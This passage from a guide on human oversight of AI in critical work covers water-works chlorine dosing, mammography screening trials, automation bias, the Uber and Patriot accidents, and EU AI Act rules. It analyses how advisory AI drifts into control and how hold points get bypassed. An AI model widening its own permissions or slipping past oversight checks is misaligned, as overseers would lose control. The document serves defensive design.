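Sharma and Pursiainen see these modes as parts of one system, which may switch between them or run several at once. They also use "human-in-command" to mean a person who writes the rules under which the system acts, whereas Kandikatla and Radeljić use it to mean a person who makes the decision, as a loan officer does. A contract that requires only "human-in-command" could therefore allow the AI system to be either an adviser or a controller.

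The two proposals conflict over fast decisions. Kandikatla and Radeljić want a self-driving car to get human confirmation, or be under strict human authority, when it manoeuvres to avoid a collision, but nobody could confirm a swerve in time. Sharma and Pursiainen are more convincing here because they allow full automation where people are physically too slow, if the system's design and safeguards make it safe.

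Neither proposal gives a clear answer for the water works. Sharma and Pursiainen assign steady operation to human-on-the-loop and high-consequence decisions to human-in-the-loop, but chlorine dosing fits both categories. For the water and wastewater sector, they discuss inspection robots and want human approval only for interventions that affect safety or continuity of service. How quickly a failure can cause harm is a better guide. The works has four hours before wrongly dosed water reaches the outlet, which is long enough for a person to approve a dose, but a pressure surge can burst the main within minutes. Neither paper tests its scheme on real failures, so both are best used as starting points for discussion.

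### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It gives voluntary advice to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, but operators can also apply it to older statistical models and rule-based automation.

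The agencies locate AI systems on the Purdue model, a common way of dividing industrial networks into levels. Level 0 contains the sensors and valves, levels 1 to 3 contain the equipment that controls and supervises them, and levels 4 and 5 contain the business network. Typically, predictive models work at levels 0 to 3 and language models work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

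That separation fits the agencies' warning that AI systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can fabricate plausible but false answers. By safety the agencies mean physical safety, as in the operation of a dam or the release of a chemical. Under this advice, a language model could summarise the water works' maintenance reports but shouldn't decide whether water is fit to leave the works.

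CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the system has no standing access to the plant. When data has to go to the business network, they recommend sending it one way, through a monitored holding area. With this design, an intruder who takes over the AI system can corrupt its advice but can't use it to reach the pumps. Bad advice can still reach the plant if an operator reads it and types it in.

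The agencies also distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. Staff can feed a passive system's recommendations into their existing process for approving changes. With an active system, problems can grow before operators notice them. The agencies want operators to limit active control that has no person in the loop, and to add points for human intervention where an AI system updates control logic. For example, a safety threshold or a second sensor could trigger the intervention.

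A passive, read-only AI system can't control a generator, but it can still cause harm by changing how people maintain it. The agencies work through a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The one risk they name is that staff replace equipment too early, which wastes money. But the system can also miss a coming failure, and if staff have stopped their regular inspections because they rely on it, the generator breaks down without warning.

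### Document search at a nuclear plant

Document search appears to be the mildest way to deploy an AI system. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced it would install a search tool called Neutron Enterprise at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant on the California coast. Atomic Canyon, a start-up, made the tool to help staff search the very large number of technical and regulatory documents a nuclear plant accumulates.

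This placement keeps the AI system away from the reactor controls. A wrong answer can affect the plant only if a worker believes it and acts on it, and the job then gets whatever approvals the plant requires. The main benefit is less time spent searching, but the plant gives up any gain from automating the engineering itself.

A search tool can still mislead the worker about what the documents say or which ones exist. If a technician asks for a valve's torque limit and the tool returns a superseded edition of the manual, the technician can catch the error by opening the document and checking its date. A missing document is harder to notice, because a search that finds four of five relevant warnings looks complete. The technician can also check more when the tool returns the page itself than when it writes a summary, since a summary can drop the word "not".

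The 2024 announcement is evidence of what the company planned, but not of how widely staff use the tool now or whether it has gained other functions. Anyone who wants to copy the arrangement should ask the company about both.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The evidence for sorting is much better. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms get a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial's design and reports on the first 80,000 women.

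A computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI-supported group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the images without them. The radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false. The system couldn't recall or clear anyone by itself.

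*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) adds the two-year results. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly clears.

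| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI-supported group did 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers, without significantly more false alarms. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization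 on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, notes that the reduction was not significant. The trial supports the claim that this placement leads to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, but it does not establish a reduction.

Among the first 80,000 women, almost all of the saving in readings came from second readings that the AI system's scores made unnecessary. In the AI-supported group, 39,996 examinations each had a first reading. Of these, 2,875 had a second reading because they scored 10, and 306 had one because the software failed to produce a score. There were also 1,584 consensus meetings of two radiologists each, which added 3,168 readings. This makes up the total of 46,345 readings that Lång and colleagues report, compared with 83,231 in the other group. They didn't measure the time saved, but estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50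 examinations an hour.

This placement limits the harm from a wrong score. A score that is too high leads to an extra reading and perhaps a needless recall, while one that is too low removes the second reader but leaves the first still looking at the images. If an intruder lowered every score to 1, the whole group would get single reading. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading does, so the attack might cause about 23 cancers to be missed among 53,000 women. Someone who counted the scores of 10 would notice within days that there were none.

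The true loss could be larger, because the radiologists also see the score. Lång and colleagues chose to show it because they expected readers to be more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones, which would reduce errors of both kinds. This bias helps only when the score is right. An image wrongly given a low score has only one reader, and the score gives that reader a reason to be less suspicious. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow over time.

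Other trials put AI systems elsewhere in the same work. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the ScreenTrustCAD study added the system as a third reader whose results the two radiologists couldn't see. A high enough score sent the images to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Used this way, the system can't make the radiologists less careful, but it saves them no work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that ScreenTrustCAD also tested one radiologist plus the system, and the system alone. Neither was inferior to ordinary double reading at finding cancer. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each image, adding AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review advises against pooling these trials with MASAI because they addressed different questions. For the same reason, a result from one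 placement shouldn't be used to justify another.

MASAI's results also may not hold in other settings, because all the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

### The choice not to deploy

CISA and its partners advise operators to check whether an established technology would meet the need before considering a newer, more complex AI system. At the water works, the established technology might be a simple controller that measures chlorine and adjusts the pump by a fixed rule. If the controller keeps the dose within a safe range, the AI system is worth its extra risk only if it offers another benefit, such as lower chemical costs. The managers should compare those savings with the cost of the additional checks, because a system that saves $20,000 a year but needs $30,000 of supervision isn't worth having.

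Leaving an AI system out can also do harm. In MASAI, radiologists working without the system found 76 fewer cancers than those working with it, in a group of nearly the same size. Cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue made up 23 of that difference, and some of the 76 might never have caused illness. Even so, a hospital that refuses the system out of caution accepts a lower detection rate. Organisations should compare the system's errors with those people make now, which many have never counted.

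A firm can also allow an AI system in one part of the work and refuse it in another. The water works could refuse to let the system control the dose and still use it to search the manuals. Agreeing on a specific use is often easier than agreeing on AI in general.

### How placement drifts

An AI system meant to advise becomes the decision-maker in practice once people stop judging its advice, a tendency related to automation bias. This can happen without anyone deciding to change the system's role. In Kandikatla and Radeljić's terms, the system's influence has risen from low to high, so its risk rating should rise too.

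Managers may try to detect this by counting how often operators accept the advice, but when errors are rare, attentive and inattentive operators accept it almost equally often. At the water works, one suggestion in 10,000 is dangerous. A perfectly attentive operator would accept about 99.99% of suggestions and an operator who has stopped looking would accept 100%, a difference of three or four rejections a year. Managers can learn more from the time operators spend on each suggestion and from a hand test that operators record before they see the advice.

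Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish a system's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, meaning what it is authorised to do with them. They expect economic and strategic pressure to widen both, and they recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires (the principle of least privilege).

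At the water works, that pressure might produce a sequence like this:

1. The AI system displays a dose, and an operator types it into the pump controller.
2. Typing is tedious, so the supplier adds an "accept" button. The system now needs a connection to the controller, and with it gains the affordance to change the dose.
3. Nobody is there to press the button at night, so the managers let suggestions take effect after ten minutes without an objection.
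4. The day shift finds this convenient and keeps the setting on.

By the fourth step the system controls the pump, though it is still described as an adviser in the manual. Each change was reasonable by itself. The second was probably the most important, because it created the path that the others use. It is also the easiest to overlook, because an operator still makes every decision at that point.

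Suppliers can also change where AI sits in the work. CISA and its partners say that some OT devices now come with built-in AI features, which may need an internet connection. They advise buyers to demand contract terms that give them details of these features and control over when to disable them. Otherwise, routinely replacing a pump controller could introduce AI where managers had decided not to use it.

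Mammography programmes may be similarly tempted to let the AI system clear low-scoring examinations by itself. In the first part of MASAI, radiologists did 30,464 first readings of examinations scored 1 to 7 and found six cancers. At 50 readings an hour, that is about 100 hours of work per cancer. Clearing these examinations without a radiologist would remove about two-thirds of the remaining readings, and Lång and colleagues mention such a stand-alone reader among the strategies others have suggested. But a radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so we can't tell from the trial how many cancers the system would miss on its own. The same lead researcher told Lund University that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening and that starting is fairly easy, so programmes would do well to record which placement of the system the evidence covers.

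The remedy is routine and takes little effort. The organisation records where the AI system sits in the work, names someone who must approve any new permission, and fills in the consequence table again whenever one is granted. Permissions that expire after a few months also help, because someone then has to justify keeping them.

### The water works' system as adviser and as controller

Suppose the managers compare two placements for the water works' system. As a controller, it changes the dose itself every 15 minutes. As an adviser, it receives a one-way copy of the sensor data and shows a recommended dose on a separate screen, and an operator decides whether to enter it. The adviser has no access to the pumps or the dose record.

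The AI system makes the same 3.5 dangerous choices a year whether it controls the pump or advises an operator. As a controller, it sends all of them to the pump. As an adviser, it sends them to the operator, who might catch nine out of ten and let through 0.35 a year. But the operator also makes 35,040 entries a year, and if one in 50,000 is a dangerous typing error, that adds 0.7 dangerous doses. The total is then about 1.05 a year instead of 3.5.

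The adviser is therefore safer on these numbers, though the operator causes two-thirds of its remaining errors. It stays safer only while the operator catches more than one in five of the dangerous suggestions. Below that rate, the operator introduces more errors by typing than they catch.

Reviewing 96 suggestions a day at two minutes each would also take 3.2 hours of staff time. The managers could have the system advise once an hour instead, which would take 48 minutes a day. There would be a quarter as many errors, but each would last four times as long, so the expected amount of wrongly dosed water would stay at about 158 cubic metres a year, compared with 526 for the controller. However, a single bad dose would affect 600 cubic metres instead of 150, and the dose would follow changes in the water less closely.

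The difference is greater under attack. An intruder who takes over the controller can cause every outcome in the consequence table, while one who takes over the adviser can only display false advice and hope that an operator enters it many times in a row. Neither placement protects against wrong sensor readings, so both still need the hand test.

The adviser's main weakness is that it is no use when nobody is on duty. If the works runs unattended at night, the managers could let the simple fixed-rule controller set the dose until morning. If they want the AI system to act during those hours, they need to set firm limits on what it can change.

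## Give people tasks they can perform

The water works' adviser is safer than its controller only if the operator catches more than one in five of the dangerous suggestions. Whether the operator can do that depends on the job the managers have assigned. "Human oversight" can mean at least four jobs: approving an action before it takes effect, monitoring a process while it runs, checking a result against independent information, and stopping the system. An operator may do one of these well and have no real chance of doing another.

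### What each job requires

| | Approving an action | Monitoring a process | Checking a result | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to judge the action before it is due | Enough to notice a problem and still act on it | Enough to finish the check before harm starts | Enough for the process to reach a safe state |
| Information | The proposed action and some evidence from outside the system | The state of the process itself, as well as the system's summary of it | A source independent of the AI system | A clear rule for when to stop, and what happens next |
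| Authority | To refuse without having to prove an error | To take over, or call someone who can | To hold the result when the two sources disagree | To stop first and explain later |
| Skill | Could make the decision unaided | Knows what normal operation looks like | Can carry out the test and read it | Has practised the stop and the work that follows |
| Workload | Few enough cases to think about each one | Short spells, with no competing task | A schedule that fits around other duties | Free to drop everything else |
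| Sign that something is missing | Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | Staff can't describe what the system has just done | Staff fill in results without taking a sample | Staff phone a manager before they act |

Time is the easiest requirement to calculate. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Last Time To Decide" for power grid operators, which is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes. When a power line overloads, for instance, the operator has to act before the line gets hot enough to disconnect automatically.

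At the water works, wrongly dosed water reaches the outlet after 4 hours. If staff need 30 minutes to close the outlet once they detect a problem, they have to detect it within 3.5 hours of the first wrong dose. In a pressure surge, it may be too late to act by the time anyone notices, so staff monitoring can't be relied on to protect the main.

The time available for approval depends on how long the process can safely wait, because nothing changes until the person decides. The water works can usually keep its old dose for a while. Railway controllers often can't wait, because Mussi and colleagues note that an accident or a technical failure can require a new schedule within minutes.

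Organizations also need to decide beforehand who has the authority to act. The rules of a power grid name a lead operator in advance, by region or by escalation to management. The night shift at the water works likewise needs to know who may close the outlet, or the operator could spend the 30 minutes on the phone. At a conference of US officials that MeriTalk (2026) covered, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said employees responsible for an AI agent need a "kill switch". With the switch they can stop the agent, but they also need permission to use it and a way to continue the work afterwards.

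Workload can be too high or too low. *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (Hauptman, 2025) cites research in which AI agents that needed too much oversight added to people's work and stress. When agents had too much autonomy, people lost track of what they were doing and couldn't correct their errors. The paper also reports large improvements when teams could adjust an agent's autonomy themselves. A plant may therefore need to try several arrangements to find a workload its staff can sustain.

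### What happens when the advice is wrong

Most of the recent experiments come from medicine and concern approval. A doctor sees a recommendation and decides whether to accept it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who received error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was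 correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

Participants didn't have to follow the advice or even read it, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. The average also covers three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

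The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. Earlier studies suggest that wrong advice does cause harm. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw systematically biased predictions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below its level without AI.

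Managers therefore can't use a person's accuracy when working alone to estimate how many errors that person will catch as an approver. An operator who would choose a safe dose 99 times out of 100 may still accept many of the unsafe doses an AI system suggests.

Doctors do reject some wrong AI answers, however. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians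 were selective about accepting CORA's answers, since pure automation bias would have brought that number close to zero.

In those 48 cases, the physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 where they thought no source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source did. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the result is relevant to checking as well as approval, because the physicians did look at evidence, but the AI system had chosen it. A physician who looks up the treatment guideline separately has a better chance of finding the passage that contradicts the answer.

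In a larger trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed samples with and without AI assistance. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after assistance in 32 observations (0.6%), and 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, or about one for every ten wrong predictions. That is much better than the dermatology result, though the comparison is rough because some pathologists would have got the same samples wrong without AI. The propagation term in the expected-loss formula should use this harm per wrong output rather than the 0.6% figure, which is low partly because the AI was rarely wrong.

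Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI product was simulated, so these figures show how readers respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how any real product performs.

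A warning about doubtful cases may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three with wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three AI models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one worked. A traffic light could help an approver decide where to spend time, but it isn't an independent check, because all three models might work from the same false record.

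In the trials with planted errors, between 30% and 50% of the advice was wrong. At the water works, only one suggestion in 10,000 is dangerous, so an operator has far less reason to stay alert. The trials may therefore understate the problem there. None of the trials tested people who have to monitor a process through a long shift or shut it down.

### Why attention fades

As a system makes fewer errors, people get less practice at finding them and fewer reminders that they occur. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard University was concerned that people will oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improves. A supplier's upgrade could therefore reduce the number of wrong outputs but increase the share of them that people miss.

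*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews research finding that people are more likely to defer to an output when it is harder to verify. It also reports that showing people the reasons for an output doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. Giving people a two-minute test they can run on the output would probably help more than giving them a better explanation.

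Joseph McNamara has seen routine approval both as a nurse practitioner and as a threat hunter who looks for intruders on US Army networks. In *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently*, he writes that he has watched clinical teams absorb recommendations until "the recommendation becomes the decision". He cites a 2024 survey in which security analysts ignored 62% of alerts. The survey concerns monitoring, and its figure may not apply elsewhere, but it illustrates how analysts commonly learn to skip alerts when most of them lead nowhere.

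Letting the AI system handle the easy cases can make the remaining work more stressful for people. At the same workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its simplest calls. Staff became more stressed because all their remaining calls were demanding and they no longer had breaks between them. A reviewer who sees only difficult cases needs more time for each one, so managers who cut the caseload by 80% can't assume they have cut the work by 80%.

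### The second operator in Uber's test cars

In March 2018, an Uber test car with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to monitor the road and take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator was looking down towards her phone, on which she had been streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact.

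The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the operator in such a situation. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond, so the operator could do this job only by watching the road throughout. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

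Uber had originally put two operators in each car, one at the wheel and one in the passenger seat who followed the system's display and recorded events. In late 2017, the company reduced this to one person, who had to watch the road and deal with the display. The change left no one else in the car who could have noticed that the driver was watching a phone.

Uber could have compensated by reviewing the video its cars recorded of the operators, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. The NTSB also found that removing the second operator made this poor oversight more harmful. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. It is uncertain whether a second operator would have saved Herzberg, because two people can become complacent together.

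After the crash, Uber returned to two operators, began to monitor their attention in real time, and changed the system so that it could brake in an emergency. The NTSB thought the second operator and the monitoring began to address the failures of supervision. The braking change was probably at least as important as the staffing change, because the car no longer lost its last protection when an operator was briefly inattentive.

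A person can also watch attentively and still be unable to help. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the National Academies workshop about a case in which people could monitor autonomous vehicles but couldn't intervene to prevent a crash.

### One minute to decide

Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to base, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

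The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. An automatic reply to an electronic query should have identified the aircraft as friendly, but the battery received no valid reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

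A person did approve the shot, but this gave little protection because the crew lacked most of what the job requires. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no access to the wider picture of aircraft in the area. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

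The rules also allowed the crew to fire in self-defence on their own authority, but nobody with a better view could tell them to hold fire. An organisation that gives someone the power to approve an action should also make it easy and respectable for them to delay it.

The US Defense Science Board's 2005 report on Patriot's performance described the system's operation as largely automatic and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, friendly flights outnumbered the ballistic missiles Patriot engaged by about 4,000 to one, so even a very low misclassification rate endangered friendly crews. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it.

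Giving operators more control helps only if they also get better information, and waiting for that information can be dangerous. If the object had been a missile, a crew that waited another minute could have died. The need for speed is a strong reason to solve the identification problem before the battle, when people have time, rather than trust a person to solve it in 60 seconds.

### What Article 14 asks for

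Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act's high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a chlorine-dosing system whose failure could endanger a town would probably qualify. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

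The system must let the people who oversee it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

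The list includes monitoring the system, stopping it and rejecting its output. It doesn't require a person to approve every action or, in general, require an independent check. However, for some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

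Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per person. An organisation could therefore give a trained, authorised operator a good stop button and 500 approvals a shift, and argue that it had complied. A regulator might reply that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that pace. The duty to make people aware of automation bias also looks weak on its own, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial had trained in evaluating AI output critically and still followed wrong advice.

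Article 14 doesn't yet apply to these systems. Its duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The list of high-risk uses includes water supply.

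### The cost of constant involvement

Officials disagree about how much human involvement is realistic. MeriTalk quotes Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, as saying that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, questioned whether, after cutbacks, agencies can keep someone involved at every step. He preferred to let AI tools do the work and report back, while restricting their privileges and monitoring them continuously.

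Constant human involvement is most justified where an error would be severe and irreversible. A person who must approve each action can also refuse one that the designers didn't foresee and that a fixed limit may not catch. But these benefits depend on the person examining each action carefully, which takes a lot of time and effort.

According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), human oversight frequently accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI agent for customer service in banking, while payments for the model's use account for 20% to 25%. These figures are widely repeated, but the article presents them as McKinsey's own analysis and doesn't give a sample or a method. The percentages exclude fixed costs, such as computer infrastructure and maintenance.

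For another task, onboarding new bank customers, McKinsey expects experts to review only 10% to 20% of the agent's runs. Suppose oversight makes up $72 of every $100 in variable costs and covers review of 15% of runs. Reviewing every run at the same price per run would cost $480, raising the total from $100 to $508. The calculation combines figures from two banking tasks, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

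An AI system can still be a good purchase when oversight makes up a large share of its cost. In McKinsey's example of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people provide oversight, yet the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. The relevant comparison is between the cost of the oversight and the harm it prevents, as it was for the lender's review team.

Banks can reduce the cost by checking only a sample of outputs. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* reports that McKinsey lists sampling among several measures that together could cut costs by more than half, but that McKinsey also urges caution in regulated work. Sampling shows how often the system is wrong, which helps managers decide whether to keep it. It is much less useful for stopping a particular error, because a random check of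 10% of outputs misses nine out of ten wrong ones.

In a letter to The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB argues that a bank should be able to explain what risk each human checkpoint controls. A software vendor has an interest in fewer checkpoints, but the test is fair. If a manager can't name the error a reviewer is supposed to catch, or the evidence that would reveal it, the reviewer probably can't either. Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there.

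### Approval and testing at the water works

The managers of the water works first consider having an operator approve every change of dose. At two minutes each, the operator could read the suggestions and little more. Suppose that a proper judgement takes five minutes, because the operator has to look at recent readings and work out a suitable dose:

96 changes × 5 minutes = 480 minutes, or 8 hours a day

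An operator on duty would spend five minutes in every 15 on approvals, day and night. The work would be repetitive, since nearly all the suggestions are safe. The operator would also rely on the same sensors as the AI system, so a dirty sensor could mislead both.

The alternative is to test the water once an hour with a separate meter, just after the dosing pump. The meter has its own sensor and no connection to the control network. It also stores the highest and lowest chlorine levels since the last test, because a wrong dose that lasts only 15 minutes could otherwise pass between two tests. Each test takes five minutes:

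24 tests × 5 minutes = 120 minutes, or 2 hours a day

If the tests work, the operator closes the outlet before any wrongly dosed water reaches the town, though testing doesn't prevent the wrong dose itself. The water takes 4 hours to reach the outlet. In the worst case, the wrong dose begins just after a test. The operator detects it an hour later and closes the outlet 30 minutes after that, with 2.5 hours to spare.

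With one test every 8 hours, the operator might not close the outlet until 8.5 hours after the wrong dose began. Bad water would have been flowing into the town for 4.5 hours by then:

600 cubic metres an hour × 4.5 hours = 2,700 cubic metres

| | Approve every change | Test every hour | Test every 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time per day | 8 hours | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Latest detection | Before the change, if the operator recognises the error | 1 hour after it | 8 hours after it |
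| Effect of a false sensor reading | May mislead the operator too | The separate meter should reveal it | The separate meter should reveal it, but perhaps too late |
| Most bad water that can reach the town | No fixed limit if the operator misses a lasting error | None | 2,700 cubic metres |

The longest safe gap between tests is 3.5 hours, the same as the deadline for deciding. Testing every three hours would take only 40 minutes a day, but hourly tests allow for a missed one. They also catch an underdose or a jammed pump.

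The operator still needs the authority to act on a bad result. If an operator closed the outlet by mistake, the town would lose a few hours of supply, well within the 24-hour limit, so the managers can tell operators to close it without asking anyone. The managers would find it harder to give that instruction if a false alarm were as harmful as the failure.

For the chlorine dose, hourly testing is therefore a better use of staff time than approval, because it takes a quarter as much. It would be useless for the pump speed, because the main could burst long before the next test.

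## Set the points where work waits for a person

Hourly tests can't protect the town's main, so dangerous commands to the pumps need a hold point, where they wait for a person. But if every action by the AI system had to wait, the operator would again spend eight hours a day on approvals, so the managers need a way to choose which actions wait.

### Choosing by consequence and reversibility

The consequence table already contains most of the information needed to decide where work should wait for a person. Actions that can do little harm and that staff can easily undo needn't wait, while actions that could break one of the limits and that nobody can undo always should. For actions between these extremes, measures less demanding than a mandatory wait often work.

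| | Staff can undo it in time | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm | Let the system act and keep a record, as with a small change of dose | Delay the final step so that someone can object, as with deleting old maintenance reports |
| Harm beyond a limit | Cap the change, release it in stages and make stopping easy, as with new dosing software | Wait for a person, or two if there is time, as with reopening the outlet after a bad test |

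An action is reversible only if someone can undo it in time. Staff can undo a wrong dose for about four hours, until the water reaches the outlet. If nobody is on duty during those hours, the dose is irreversible in practice.

A series of small actions can also do as much harm as a large one. If an AI system may pay invoices of up to $10,000 without approval, it could pay a false supplier $9,000 a hundred times, and no payment would wait for a person. The hold point should therefore depend on the total paid as well as the size of each payment.

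Most hold points slow somebody down, and people under pressure find ways around them. The delays below are rough estimates, and an organisation should measure its own.

| Measure | Delay it adds | How people come to bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on size | None within the cap, then minutes or hours until a person answers | They split a large change into small ones, or raise the cap after too many night calls |
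| Cap on rate | Large changes take longer, including urgent ones | An engineer turns it off for a test and forgets to restore it |
| Staged release | Days or weeks before the last site gets the change | They label ordinary changes as emergencies |
| Second authorised person | Minutes if both are on duty, hours if one is asleep | They share a password, or the second person signs without looking |
| Separate custody of backups | None in daily work, perhaps an hour when someone needs the backup | Someone stores the backup password with the ordinary ones |
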